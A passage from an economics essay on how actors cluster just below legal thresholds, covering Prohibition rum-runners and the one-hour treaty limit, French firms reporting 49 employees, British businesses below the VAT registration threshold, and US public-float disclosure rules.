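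*The I'm Alone Case* (Skoglund, 1968) uses State Department papers to reconstruct the dispute that followed. The Treasury first defended the sinking under the twelve-mile customs law. The State Department thought that argument would be hopeless with Canada and relied on the treaty instead, which meant proving both the schooner's distance from shore and her speed. The Coast Guard's estimates of where the chase began ranged from 8.6 to 10.6 miles, the official American reply gave 10.8, and Randell said at least 14½. The Americans put the schooner's speed at 12 knots or more. Their figures placed her about a mile inside the limit, but at Randell's distance she was outside it unless she could sail faster than 14 knots. John Read, the Canadian government's legal adviser, called the formula "elastic, vague and unworkable", according to *End of the Old Order*.

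The United States and Canada also disagreed about whether a chase could start inside the one-hour line and end on the high seas. International law allowed "hot pursuit" from territorial waters, and the Americans wanted to extend this by analogy to chases that began inside the one-hour line. Otherwise, they argued, any smuggler could ignore an order to stop and sail over the line, and the treaty would be worthless. Canada replied that this did not justify breaking the treaty.

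The two commissioners who heard the case never settled the question about pursuit. They reported in 1935 that the deliberate sinking was unlawful even if the pursuit was lawful. By then American investigators had found that the schooner's real owners were American bootleggers, so the commissioners awarded nothing for the ship or cargo, for which Canada had claimed $268,386.68. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $50,666, of which $25,000 went to Canada and the rest to the crew and Mainguy's widow.

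### The Anti-Smuggling Act of 1935

Prohibition ended in December 1933, but smugglers could still make money by bringing in liquor without paying duty. The Anti-Smuggling Act of August 1935 allowed the President to proclaim a customs-enforcement area around ships if he found that they were hovering off the coast and that their presence encouraged smuggling. The area could extend up to 100 nautical miles from the ships, but no more than 50 miles beyond customs waters. Where customs waters extended twelve miles, the area could reach 62 miles from shore.

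This was a form of designation. Captains on Rum Row had anchored just past a known line, but under the 1935 Act the President could wait to see where a ship anchored and then draw the line around it. The Act still had an outer limit, but a 20-knot boat would have needed more than three hours to reach a ship at 62 miles, so the water just past the limit was a poor place to do business. The Act didn't override treaties, so foreign governments could still hold the United States to its agreements with them. The Act also came too late for us to learn how proclamations would have affected Rum Row.

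### Where the ships went

In 1924 and 1925 the liquor ships were much farther out than three miles. The Frances E and the Hazel E. Herman lay at 16 miles, the Over the Top at 19 and the Marjorie E. Bachman at 21.2. A telegram in the Otago Daily Times' *Blockade of Rum Row* (1925) reported a line of 12 ships 22 miles off Boston. These positions are only weak evidence of bunching at the new one-hour limit, which would be 22 miles out for contact boats that averaged 22 miles an hour. The speeds come from boats captured in the Gulf of Mexico, and four of the five positions come from ships that the Coast Guard caught, which may not be typical.

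The treaty also doesn't explain the whole move. Some ships had already moved farther out after the Henry L. Marshall rulings, which Sea History (2019) traces to a customs law of 1799. Captains seem to have responded to the risk of seizure as they perceived it, regardless of what their governments said about the law.

Some suppliers left the high seas. Smugglers towed seven or eight old hulks full of liquor from Nassau to Gun Cay, an uninhabited Bahamian island about 42 miles from Florida. American speedboats loaded there and spread out "like a fan" during the night, as a Coast Guard intelligence officer told the British ambassador. The hulks lay in British territorial waters, where the Coast Guard had no powers, so the United States could not reach them however far it extended its own limit.

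The longer trip was hard on small operators. A fisherman could row or motor out three miles on a calm evening, but crossing twenty miles of open sea at night required a bigger boat, a powerful engine and preferably a radio. Skoglund writes that by 1929 the fishermen had gone back to fishing and well-armed professional gangsters had replaced them. Defense Media Network reports that five syndicates eventually ran the whole New York liquor trade. Heavier patrols would also have favoured large organisations, so the wider limit was probably only part of the reason for this shift.

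### More water and more patrol boats

A wider belt also means more water to watch. Along 100 nautical miles of straight coast, a three-mile belt covers 300 square nautical miles and a twelve-mile belt covers 1,200, or four times as much. The ratio is slightly higher around a headland and slightly lower in a bay. For a 20-knot boat, the one-hour limit is 20 miles out, and the belt covers 2,000 square nautical miles.

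In October 1923 the Coast Guard's commandant, William Reynolds, asked for 20 new seagoing cutters, 200 coastal patrol cutters, 90 fast picket boats and 3,500 more men, at a cost of $20 million, according to Thiesen. Andrew Mellon, the Treasury Secretary, recommended $28.5 million, and Congress provided about $13 million. To save time, the Coast Guard took 20 old Navy destroyers instead of building new cutters. The captain of one called it an "appalling mass of junk". The Coast Guard's annual budget rose from $9.3 million in 1923 to more than $24 million in 1927.

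Sea History reports that Coast Guard personnel grew from 4,364 to 9,265 in two years, and that the service added the 20 destroyers, 223 vessels of the "cabin cruiser" type and 100 smaller motorboats to its original 89 patrol vessels. The total of 432 was nearly five times the original number, so the fleet grew slightly faster than the area of the belt it patrolled, which widened from three miles to twelve. This comparison is crude because it counts a destroyer and a motorboat as equal, but it suggests that the Coast Guard would have been spread very thin without the new boats.

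A rough calculation suggests how much the number of patrol boats mattered. Suppose patrol boats are spread evenly over the belt, and a 20-knot contact boat has a 1 per cent chance of meeting one in each minute of its trip. From three miles out the trip takes nine minutes, so the chance of an encounter is about 9 per cent. If the belt widens to twelve miles and the number of patrol boats stays the same, each has four times as much water to cover, and the chance in any minute falls to a quarter of 1 per cent. But the trip now takes 36 minutes, so the chance of an encounter is still about 9 per cent. Four times as many patrol boats would raise it to about 30 per cent in either belt. On these assumptions, the chance of an encounter depends on the number of patrol boats but not on the width of the belt.

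In practice, Coast Guard destroyers and cutters circled the liquor ships to scare off customers while smaller boats waited inshore for whatever got past, so the boats weren't spread evenly. A longer trip also helped in two ways the calculation leaves out. It gave a picket boat time to run down a slower smuggler, and it made it more likely that bad weather would keep small craft at home. The treaty also let officers seize the supply ship, which extra boats alone would not have allowed. But circling a ship on the high seas didn't require the right to board it, so the Coast Guard could have done much of this enforcement without a treaty.

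### The blockade of 1925

The limit moved when the treaty took effect in May 1924, before most of the new boats were ready, so the effects of the limit and the boats can be separated a little. The first refurbished destroyer went to sea that summer with a crew made up mostly of raw recruits, and most of the 75-foot patrol boats entered service only by 1925, according to Thiesen. For much of a year, the new limit was in force without the fleet to enforce it. Trade seems to have been poor in that period, as Judge Thomas thought that business had been slow for the Over the Top in October 1924. But the ships were still there the following spring, when the Otago Daily Times' *Rum-Running* (1925) described a rum fleet off the coast from New Jersey to Connecticut.

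The same telegram, dated May 4, reported that more than sixty fast vessels had gathered at Staten Island with orders to shoot first and investigate afterwards. The Hokitika Guardian's *Rum Row Battle* (1925) reported that the liquor shortage on Broadway had become much worse within days. By May 21 a single ship remained on Rum Row. The Evening Post's *Only One Left* (1925) reported that thirteen liquor ships had docked at Halifax. Some were unloading to return to ordinary freight, but many crews were said to be waiting there because they believed the campaign wouldn't last.

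They had some reason to think so. The June 3 telegram about the 12 ships off Boston reported that they were returning and that the local Coast Guard chief had asked Washington for three more destroyers and a seaplane. The legal limit did not change during those weeks. The fleet left New York when the patrols arrived, and within a month ships were gathering again off another port. This is fairly good evidence that the patrols cleared Rum Row, although it comes from short press telegrams and officials had an obvious interest in announcing a victory.

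The two effects are much harder to separate over the longer run. Sea History says the new forces had "virtually dispersed" Rum Row by early 1927, but smugglers moved their transfers farther offshore or brought liquor in on vessels that looked like ordinary coastal traffic. Canada had meanwhile agreed to share information about suspected smugglers and to refuse clearance to ships carrying contraband to American ports, and the Coast Guard had begun to break the syndicates' radio codes. Defense Media Network reports that the Coast Guard took 649 captured boats into its own fleet during Prohibition, but it doesn't break the figure down by year, so we can't tell from it whether seizures rose after the limit moved.

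Officials disagreed about the treaty's value. According to Skoglund, Canada said in 1929 that smuggling had fallen to an eighth of its 1924 level and cited this as proof that the treaty worked. A Coast Guard admiral wrote the same year that the one-hour treaty was "of comparatively little use to us". Neither was neutral, since Canada wanted to show that the Americans could manage without chasing ships across the line, and the admiral was complaining that a draft reply to Canada sounded too grateful. Both could have been roughly right if smuggling by sea fell sharply, mainly because of the patrols.

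## French firms that stop at 49 employees

French firms report their number of employees on their tax returns, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year, whereas nobody kept a reliable count of the ships on Rum Row. Economists can therefore measure the bunch at 49 employees and estimate what the rules behind it cost, but they disagree about how much of the bunch is real.

### What begins at 50

The rules changed little between 2000 and 2015. According to Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, a firm that reached 50 employees in those years had to:

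- hold elections for a works council, a body of staff representatives, and give it a room, a budget of 0.2 per cent of the wage bill and 20 paid hours a month for each elected member
- set up a health and safety committee
- share profits with its staff in years when the return on equity passed 5 per cent
- draw up a plan to save jobs before making ten or more people redundant within 30 days
- report all its employment contracts to the government every month.

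The main duties began only after a firm had employed 50 or more people for some time. In 2015, for example, a firm had to set up a works council once it had spent 12 months at 50 or more employees within the past three years, and a profit-sharing scheme once it had spent six months at that size in one financial year.

On tax returns for 2018, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and only 537 reported 50, according to *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for the government institute France Stratégie. Firms are also more likely to stay at 49 than at nearby sizes. Garicano and colleagues found that 12 per cent of manufacturers with 49 employees reported the same number two years running, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52. American firms, which didn't face the French rules,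 don't cluster just below 50.

### Measuring the bunch

The bunching estimator separately measures the extra firms below the threshold and the missing firms above it, which a simple ratio of firms at 49 to firms at 50 can't do. Emmanuel Saez used an early version in 2010 to study kinks in the American income tax. Raj Chetty and co-authors added a fitted curve in a 2011 study of Danish tax records, and Kleven and Waseem adapted the method to notches in their work on Pakistan. The estimator has four steps.

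1. Sort the cases into narrow bins and count the cases in each.
2. Set aside a window of bins around the line, where the rule may have changed the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the remaining bins and extend it across the window. The curve estimates how many cases each bin would hold without the rule.
4. Below the line, add up the amounts by which the actual counts exceed the curve. Above the line, add up the amounts by which they fall short.

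If *c* is the actual count in a bin and *ĉ* is the count on the fitted curve, the excess mass is

*B* = Σ (*c* − *ĉ*), summed over the bins in the window below the line,

and the gap is

*M* = Σ (*ĉ* − *c*), summed over the bins in the window above it.

In this invented example, the window runs from 46 to 55 employees. The firm counts in the other bins lie on a straight line that falls by ten firms per bin.

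| Employees | Actual firms | Fitted firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–43 | 290 | 290 | 0 |
| 44–45 | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| 46–47 | 300 | 270 | +30 |
| 48–49 | 400 | 260 | +140 |
| 50–51 | 150 | 250 | −100 |
| 52–53 | 190 | 240 | −50 |
| 54–55 | 210 | 230 | −20 |
| 56–57 | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| 58–59 | 210 | 210 | 0 |

The excess mass is 30 + 140 = 170 firms, and the gap is 100 + 50 + 20 = 170 firms. The two should be roughly equal at a notch, because the firms in the bunch are the ones missing from the other side. Kleven and Waseem therefore move the upper edge of the window until the two match.

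Researchers usually divide the excess by the height of the curve near the line to compare large and small populations. The curve predicts 260 firms at 48 and 49 employees together, or 130 at each size, and dividing the excess of 170 by 130 gives about 1.3. The bunch therefore contains as many extra firms as would normally be spread over 1.3 sizes. The raw ratio exaggerates the bunch, because the bin just below the line holds 2.7 times as many firms as the bin just above it but only 54 per cent more than the curve predicts.

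Kleven and Waseem also use the people left in the dominated range to estimate how large the bunch would be without frictions. If a share *a* of the expected number remains, their estimate is *B* / (1 − *a*). Suppose the dominated range in the example covers 50 and 51 employees. The curve predicts 250 firms there and 150 remain, so *a* is 0.6, and the bunch without frictions would be 170 / 0.4 = 425 firms. The correction doesn't distinguish firms that overlooked the rule from firms that knew about it but couldn't easily adjust.

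### The cost of the 50th worker

Garicano and colleagues wanted to know what the French rules cost, so they needed a model of why firms differ in size. They took one from the economist Robert Lucas, in which people differ in managerial ability and abler managers run larger firms. A manager of ability *α* with *n* workers earns

*α* *f*(*n*) − *wn* with up to 49 workers, and

*α* *f*(*n*) − *τwn* − *F* with 50 or more.

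Here *α* *f*(*n*) is the firm's output and *w* is the wage. The rules multiply the cost of each worker by *τ* and add a fixed cost *F*. Managers who would otherwise run firms with slightly more than 50 employees earn more by stopping at 49. More able managers still go past the threshold, but they hire fewer people than they would without the rules because each worker costs more.

They used a power law instead of a polynomial, in which the number of firms of size *n* is proportional to *n* raised to a fixed negative power. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A fixed cost would produce a bunch and a gap, and then the line would continue as before. A cost on every worker also shrinks all the larger firms by the same proportion, so the line resumes at a lower level, and the cost per worker can be calculated from the size of that drop.

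They fitted the model to 41,067 manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. The rules appeared to raise the cost of each worker by 2.3 per cent, and the gap ended at about 59 employees. According to the model the gap should be empty, but they attributed the firms in it to errors in measuring employment and to the cost of hiring many people at once, which can leave a growing firm in the gap for a year or two.

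The estimated fixed cost was negative, at −0.94 of one worker's annual wage. The researchers suggested that the records firms must keep for the government might also help them run their businesses better. Hiring the 50th worker therefore adds a regulatory cost of 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about 0.21 of a worker's annual wage. That was roughly €6,700 a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the payroll of a firm with 50 workers, far below the 3.5 per cent that Goubault expected to pay for a 50th worker. Each further worker costs an extra 2.3 per cent of their wage.

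These figures depend on how quickly a firm's efficiency falls as it grows, which the model takes from other research. With other published values, the estimated cost per worker ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent.

### The loss to the economy

The published version of the study estimates the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages can fall freely. The rules make large firms want fewer workers, but if wages fall far enough, other firms hire the workers they don't, and the rules cause no unemployment. The output lost because people work in the wrong firms is then only about 0.02 per cent of GDP. Nearly all of the 1.3 per cent is the cost of complying with the rules, which the calculation treats as waste.

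The larger figure assumes that wages fall only 70 per cent as far as they would in a free market, because France has a high minimum wage and strong unions. Garicano and colleagues chose 70 per cent because it matches the gap between French and American long-run unemployment. Under this assumption, labour stays too expensive, about 140,000 jobs disappear, and unemployment accounts for most of the loss. Their earlier draft put the loss below 1 per cent with flexible wages and above 5 per cent with rigid ones, so the larger figure depends at least as much on how French wages adjust as on the firms that stop at 49 employees.

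Treating compliance as waste is also debatable, since staff may value a works council or a safety committee. Garicano and colleagues argue that if staff did, they would accept lower pay at firms that had to provide them, but wages don't drop at 50 employees. This is reasonable evidence that workers place little value on these provisions, although they may not know about them when they take a job. The wage comparison also leaves out benefits to other people, such as lower public health costs if there are fewer accidents.

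### The curve nobody can see

Sören Blomquist, Whitney Newey and co-authors have raised a more basic objection to bunching estimates. Researchers usually want to know how strongly people respond to a rule, but the same bunch could come from a strong response among a few people near the line or a weak response among many. To tell these apart, researchers have to assume how many people would have been near the line without the rule, because the rule has changed how many are there.

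Suppose that, in the invented table, 300 firms instead of 260 would have had 48 or 49 employees without the rule, for some reason unrelated to the law. The excess would then be 130 firms instead of 170, but every bin outside the window would look the same, so a better-fitting curve wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Defenders of the method can reply that a large lump of firms is unlikely to fall just below a legal line by chance. They can also assume a limit on how sharply the curve bends, which gives a range instead of a single estimate. Blomquist and co-authors accept that a change in the rules can help too, if people's circumstances stay much the same. The Pakistani reform helped in this way, because the bunches disappeared when the notches did. For France, comparison with the American distribution is a weaker check of the same kind.

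These replies support the sharp spike at 49 better than they support the estimated cost of the rules. The 2.3 per cent estimate comes mainly from the lower line for all firms above 50, so it depends on the power law holding over a wide range of sizes. Mikayelyan and colleagues point out that other economic, social or institutional causes could also bend that line.

### Forty-nine on paper

French employers give a headcount on their tax returns and also report each employee separately to the social-security system, which needs the information to work out pensions and benefits. Askenazy and colleagues used the social-security records to rebuild the headcount each firm should have put on its tax return, in a working paper that contains the detailed evidence behind the policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. In 2006 and 2015, the number of firms spiked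 at 48 and 49 employees in the tax returns but not in the rebuilt headcounts.

The mistakes on the tax returns follow a pattern that random error can't easily produce, which makes it less likely that the rebuilt figures are inaccurate and have blurred a real spike. The share of firms that understate their headcount by exactly one jumps at a true size of 50, the share that understate it by exactly two jumps at 51, and so on, with visible peaks among firms more than 20 employees over the line. In each case the understatement brings the declared figure down to 49. Overstatements show no matching peaks.

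An employer who misreports headcount on the tax return rarely risks a fine, because tax officials generally don't use the figure to calculate tax. A false figure may also mislead unions and employees, who can find it in the public commercial register. The law bases the main duties on a different count, which weights part-time staff by their hours. Until 2016, unions and employees could not calculate that count, because only an auditor appointed by the works council could see all the necessary records. Staff at a firm without a council therefore could not prove that it should have one.

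Lying about headcount also seems to let firms avoid setting up a works council. The share of firms with a council rises from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount reaches 50, but it doesn't jump when the true headcount reaches 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time workers hadn't reported an election.

Employees who do challenge the count can wait years for a ruling. In one case, the employer's auditor put the workforce at 49.98 in November 2004, while the works council's auditor put it at 50.31. Workers went to court in 2009 to claim their share of the profits, and France's highest civil court accepted the higher figure in 2017.

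In 2016, Garicano and colleagues considered whether firms misreport their headcount but doubted that it mattered much, citing heavy penalties and the 2,190 officials who monitored firms in 2009. Askenazy and colleagues answer that those officials look for undeclared workers and don't check the headcount on tax returns. Garicano and colleagues also noted that investment per worker spikes just below 50, as it should if firms buy machines instead of hiring. But the spike could also come from misreporting, because a firm that hides five workers and reports its investment honestly will appear to invest more per worker.

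Their better reply is that the social-security data give almost the same cost per worker (2.1 or 2.2 per cent) as the tax data for the same year (2.0 per cent). The estimate therefore holds without the spike, but it then depends almost entirely on the power law, where Blomquist's objection is strongest.

Some firms probably do hold back from growing. Using social-security data, Mikayelyan and colleagues found slightly more firms with 30 to 50 employees than a power law predicts, and these firms grew slightly more slowly. They found no sign that firms were avoiding the threshold by using subsidiaries, machines or interns, although individual owners certainly start second companies. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees added about as many real workers the next year as firms just over the threshold. *How much do legal size-contingent thresholds impact the size distribution*,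 a 2010 working paper from the French statistical office, estimated that without any size thresholds the share of firms with fewer than ten employees would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points. These findings suggest that the thresholds have a small real effect spread over a wide range of firm sizes, and that the tall spike at 49 comes mostly from how firms report their headcount.

The duties are costly for owners even though their effect on firm size is small. Firms that declare 50 or more employees earn about €55,000 a year less in profit than firms just below the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. Much of that money goes to staff, so owners may have a strong reason to avoid the duties even if they cost the economy as a whole very little.

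### Five years' grace

The PACTE law of May 2019 kept the 50-employee threshold but changed how long a firm must stay at or above it before the added duties apply. Since January 2020, a firm counts as having crossed a threshold only after reaching or exceeding it for five consecutive calendar years, according to the law firm Soulier Avocats. If the firm then spends one full calendar year below the threshold, the duties lapse and return only after another five consecutive years at or above it.

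Ucanss' *Harmonisation des seuils sociaux instituée par la Loi Pacte* (2019), a technical note for social-security bodies, lists profit-sharing among the duties that moved to the new system. But the older Labour Code count still applies to the staff committees that replaced works councils and to union delegates, so the five-year rule probably doesn't apply to them.

For the duties it does cover, the delay helps some firms much more than others. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, putting off a permanent annual cost for five years reduces its present value by about 22 per cent, so a firm that expects to keep growing still has most of its old reason to stop at 49. But firms that need extra staff for only two or three years can now hire them without incurring these duties at all. An employer could also avoid the duties indefinitely by dropping to 49 for one year in every five, instead of staying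 at 49 permanently.

The spike at 49 employees in the tax returns has shrunk. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the ratio of firms with 50 or 51 employees to firms with 48 or 49 rose from 0.38 in 2017 to 0.45 in 2019 and 0.52 in 2022. If firm sizes follow the power law that Garicano and colleagues estimated, the ratio would be about 0.93 without bunching, so substantial bunching remained in 2022.

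PACTE may have contributed, since employers with five years' grace have less reason to falsely declare 49 employees. But the ratio began to rise before the law took effect. In 2018 the agency that collects social-security contributions also began sending firms its own count of their employees, which may have led them to correct their tax returns. The social-security data had no marked spike to begin with, and the small excess of firms between 30 and 50 employees hadn't changed by 2022. A firm that first reached 50 in 2020 would not have completed its five years until the end of 2024, so these figures can't show what firms do when the grace period runs out.

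In October 2024 a French senator proposed raising the threshold for these duties from 50 employees to 100 (Sautarel 2024, *tendant à relever de 50 à 100 salariés le seuil d’effectifs*). Firms with 50 to 99 employees would no longer have to meet them, but the jump in cost at the new threshold would probably be larger, because the cost per worker would start applying to 100 people at once. If the estimates by Garicano and colleagues still held at that size, crossing the threshold would cost a firm about 1.4 workers' wages instead of 0.2.

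## British businesses at the VAT threshold, before and after it rose

A British business must register for value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, once its turnover over twelve months passes a threshold. Governments raised the threshold every year for more than a decade, held it at £85,000 from 2017, and raised it to £90,000 in April 2024. These changes make it possible to observe what happens to businesses bunched just below a threshold when it moves, which isn't possible in France because the threshold there has stayed at 50 employees.

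### What crossing costs

A registered business adds VAT, usually 20 per cent, to its prices and passes the money to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. It can reclaim the VAT on its own purchases. An unregistered business does neither. A business must register if its taxable turnover exceeded £90,000 in the last 12 months, or if it expects to exceed that amount in the next 30 days alone, according to ICAEW's *HMRC reminds businesses to register for VAT* (2026). The threshold for deregistering is £88,000, as Tax Journal reported.

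Suppose a decorator works alone for households that buy their own paint, so she has almost no VAT to reclaim. If she takes £90,000 in a year and isn't registered, she keeps £90,000 before income tax. If she is registered and takes £91,000, and her customers won't pay more than they do now, a sixth of her takings is VAT. She owes £15,167 and keeps £75,833, which is £14,167 less than if she had stopped at £90,000. She would have to do a fifth more work and take £108,000 to keep £90,000 again, so her dominated range is £18,000 wide.

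Other businesses lose much less. A builder who spends £30,000 a year on materials, VAT included, can reclaim £5,000 of it. If the decorator worked only for VAT-registered companies, she could add 20 per cent to her bills and her customers would claim it back. Her only burden would then be the paperwork, and she would gain overall if she could reclaim enough VAT on her own purchases.

### Who bunches and who registers by choice

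Many businesses register before they have to. For *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues linked VAT returns to the corporation tax records of 968,353 companies from April 2004 to April 2015. On average, 43 per cent of the companies below the threshold had registered anyway. About half of the companies that were registered and below the threshold in the first year were still both three years later, so most of them probably weren't below the threshold because of one bad year.

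They measured the bunch with the estimator from the French case, using bins £1,000 wide, and got 1.36, with a standard error of 0.20. The bunch therefore held about as many extra companies as would normally be found in a £1,400 range of turnover. If every company had been in the decorator's position and had responded, the bunch would have been at least seven times as large, because her dominated range would have been at least £10,000 wide at the thresholds and tax rates of those years.

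Companies were more likely to register for VAT by choice if they spent more on inputs, sold less to the public and faced less competition, which makes it easier to raise prices. A change of one standard deviation in any of these changed the probability of registering by four or five percentage points. The effect of selling to the public disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared each company only with itself over time. That test was weak, because a company's mix of customers rarely changes much in a few years.

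Bunching followed roughly the reverse pattern. Among companies unlikely to register by choice, the bunching estimate rose from 0.5 in the industries that sold least to the public to about 1.4 in those that sold most, and it reached 1.7 in the most competitive industries. Among companies likely to register by choice, it was low across industries.

These records leave out unregistered sole traders like the decorator. Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, used HMRC counts that include them. It estimated an excess of about 26,000 businesses below the threshold in 2018–19, made up of 11,866 companies, 12,192 sole traders and 2,237 partnerships. It gives examples of plumbers who don't take on an apprentice and contractors who stop working in February. City AM's *UK firms deliberately halting growth to dodge VAT* adds guesthouses that close for the winter and owners who split one business into several.

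Some businesses just below the threshold may be underreporting their turnover. Liu and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this but had no obvious way to separate it from real cutbacks. Later research at Warwick University, cited in Rosenbaum's *The VAT cliff edge*, concluded that the cutbacks were genuine. In 2017 the Office of Tax Simplification, then the government's adviser on simpler tax rules, also found that small businesses deliberately limit their turnover to stay below the threshold, which distorts their growth. This was its main finding on the threshold, according to HM Treasury's *VAT Threshold Call for Evidence Summary of Responses*.

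### Did the bunch follow the line?

The VAT threshold rose from £58,000 in 2004/05 to £81,000 in 2014/15, and in every year Liu and colleagues found businesses bunched sharply below that year's threshold. *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023), by the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, also shows the bunch moving up with each rise.

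| Year | Threshold | State of the bunch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 to 2014/15 | £58,000, rising to £81,000 | Sharp below each year's threshold (companies only) | Liu and colleagues |
| 2017/18 | £85,000 | 23,000 businesses | OBR |
| 2018/19 | £85,000 | About 26,000 businesses | Tax Policy Associates |
| 2021/22 | £85,000 | 21,752 businesses in the last £1,000 below the line, 10,096 in the first £1,000 above it | Rosenbaum |
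| 2025/26 | £85,000 (assumed) | 44,000 businesses (2023 forecast) | OBR |

Until 2017 the VAT threshold rose roughly in line with inflation, so it hardly changed in real terms. A business's turnover could rise with it through price increases alone. Evidence from those years shows that businesses stopped keeping their turnover below the old threshold once the law changed, but it doesn't show what they would do after a large real increase.

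During the freeze, inflation pushed more businesses' turnover up to the threshold each year, and the number stopping just below it grew. The OBR had actual figures only up to 2019–20. It forecast that by 2025–26 the number of businesses holding back would nearly double from its 2017–18 level, and that the turnover they gave up would rise from £110 million to £350 million a year. The average per business would rise from about £4,800 to about £8,000. But the OBR expected many more businesses to cross the threshold than to stop below it, since it estimated that the freeze would bring 169,000 extra firms into VAT by 2027–28.

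The VAT threshold rose to £90,000 in April 2024, ending the freeze two years earlier than the OBR had assumed. No published counts seem to show yet whether the bunching just below the threshold moved up with it. HMRC gave Rosenbaum figures up to 2021/22 and said it was still processing later ones.

Some figures published since then don't answer the question, because HMRC's *Annual UK VAT statistics 2024 to 2025 commentary* (2025) counts only businesses registered for VAT and so leaves out everyone who stayed below the threshold to avoid registering. In early 2026 City AM reported an accounting firm's analysis of HMRC data, in which the number of firms with turnover below £90,000 had risen by 1.9 per cent in a year to 683,700, while the number between £90,000 and £150,000 had fallen by 8.5 per cent, from 306,300 to 280,400. City AM took this as evidence that firms were suppressing their growth.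 Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, objected in the House of Lords that the figures omit unregistered businesses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Small Businesses* (2026), though he accepted that other evidence had established the bunching.

The comparison may also be misleading because the bands changed. HMRC sorts traders into a band from £1 to the threshold and another from the threshold to £150,000. If it used each year's own threshold, as the labels suggest, the upper band narrowed from £65,000 to £60,000 when the threshold rose. If traders were spread evenly across the band, that alone would account for about 23,600 of the total fall of 25,900.

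### Raising it, cutting it or phasing it in

Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, promised in June 2026 to raise the threshold to £150,000. The party put the initial cost at more than £2 billion and said the change would help 320,000 firms (Alencar, 2026, *Reform UK would raise VAT threshold to £150,000*). Others want smaller increases. IPSE, which campaigns for the self-employed, has asked for £120,000, and the accounting firm in City AM's report wanted £115,000, which it says would match inflation since 2017. They argue that small businesses could grow further before they had to deal with the paperwork, and that those that did have to could better afford it.

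Raising the threshold to £150,000 would free the businesses now stuck below £90,000, but a bunch would very likely form below the new threshold, as IPSE concedes. The loss from crossing it would also be larger than at the present threshold, which Farage called "a brutal cliff edge". A decorator who crossed at £150,000 would owe £25,000 in VAT instead of £15,000, and her dominated range would be £30,000 wide. Fewer businesses are that large, so the new bunch might not contain more of them, but each could have more to lose by growing.

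The Windsor Framework, the agreement with the EU on trade in Northern Ireland, is also a legal obstacle. Livermore told the Lords that it caps the threshold there at just over £90,000, and that this limits what the government can do in the rest of the country.

The case for a much lower threshold is that the present one protects small firms from larger, more productive competitors, as the Tax Foundation argues. The Resolution Foundation's *2p switch from National Insurance to Income Tax could raise £6 billion* recommends lowering the threshold over time to stop the bunching. The Independent reported that Torsten Bell, now a minister, had championed a cut to £30,000 when he ran the think tank. At that level the decorator would owe only £5,000 on crossing, and her dominated range would be £6,000 wide. Few people who work full time could afford to keep their turnover below £30,000 to avoid the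 tax.

Businesses may still bunch below a low threshold, though. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Finland that found substantial bunching below a threshold of only €8,500, mainly because of compliance costs. Cutting the threshold sharply would also add many taxpayers for little revenue. Tax Adviser's *Meaningful VAT reform* quotes a 2017 estimate by the Office of Tax Simplification of 400,000 to 600,000 extra taxpayers and £1 billion to £1.5 billion in revenue. That is about £2,500 per taxpayer, before subtracting HMRC's costs and the taxpayers' own.

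A gradual phase-in could remove the jump, which neither proposal does. For example, the decorator might have to hand over none of the VAT in her takings at £90,000, all of it at £120,000, and a steadily rising share in between.

| Takings | Keeps under the present rule | Keeps with a phase-in to £120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £90,000 | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| £91,000 | £75,833 | £90,494 |
| £100,000 | £83,333 | £94,444 |
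| £108,000 | £90,000 | £97,200 |
| £120,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |

She would never lose money by working more, so the notch would become close to a kink. Judging by the Pakistani reform, most of the sharp bunch would probably disappear. But the phase-in would weaken the incentive to grow across a much wider range. A decorator who takes £115,000 now keeps about 83p of her next pound, and under the phase-in she would keep about 22p. A shorter phase-in would be worse, because if it ended before £112,500 she would again lose money on some of her extra work. The government would also collect less from every business with turnover between £90,000 and £120,000. Unless it excused those businesses from keeping VAT records, a small notch would remain at £90,000.

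### American companies and the public float

American securities law provides a case of what happens to a bunch when its threshold is abolished, which British data don't yet show. Several American disclosure rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected the floats that listed companies reported from 1994 to 2018 and studied three thresholds.

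- From 1992 to 2008, companies with a float below $25 million could disclose less about their finances and management, provided their revenue was also below $25 million.
- From 2002, companies below $75 million didn't have to pay an outside auditor to check their internal controls.
- From 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million had that exemption and several others.

Companies bunched below each threshold only while its rules were in force. Ewens and colleagues could therefore use the distribution from the years before and after to estimate what would have happened without the rules, instead of relying only on a fitted curve.

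Companies near a threshold mostly kept their float down by replacing equity with debt, without changing their operations. Other researchers had already estimated the cost of taking on too much debt. Ewens and colleagues looked for the company furthest above the threshold that would still find it worthwhile to get back below it. For that company, the cost of the extra debt should equal the cost of the rules. They extended this result to other companies and estimated that the rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 per cent of its market value. A later summary by Columbia Business School gives 4.3 per cent, and 1.2 to 1.8 per cent for companies near certain thresholds.

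Many people blame such costs for the fall in the number of listed American companies. On these estimates, removing all the costs would have raised a private company's annual chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95 to 1.4 per cent. That would account for only 7.4 per cent of the decline in that chance from its level before 2000.

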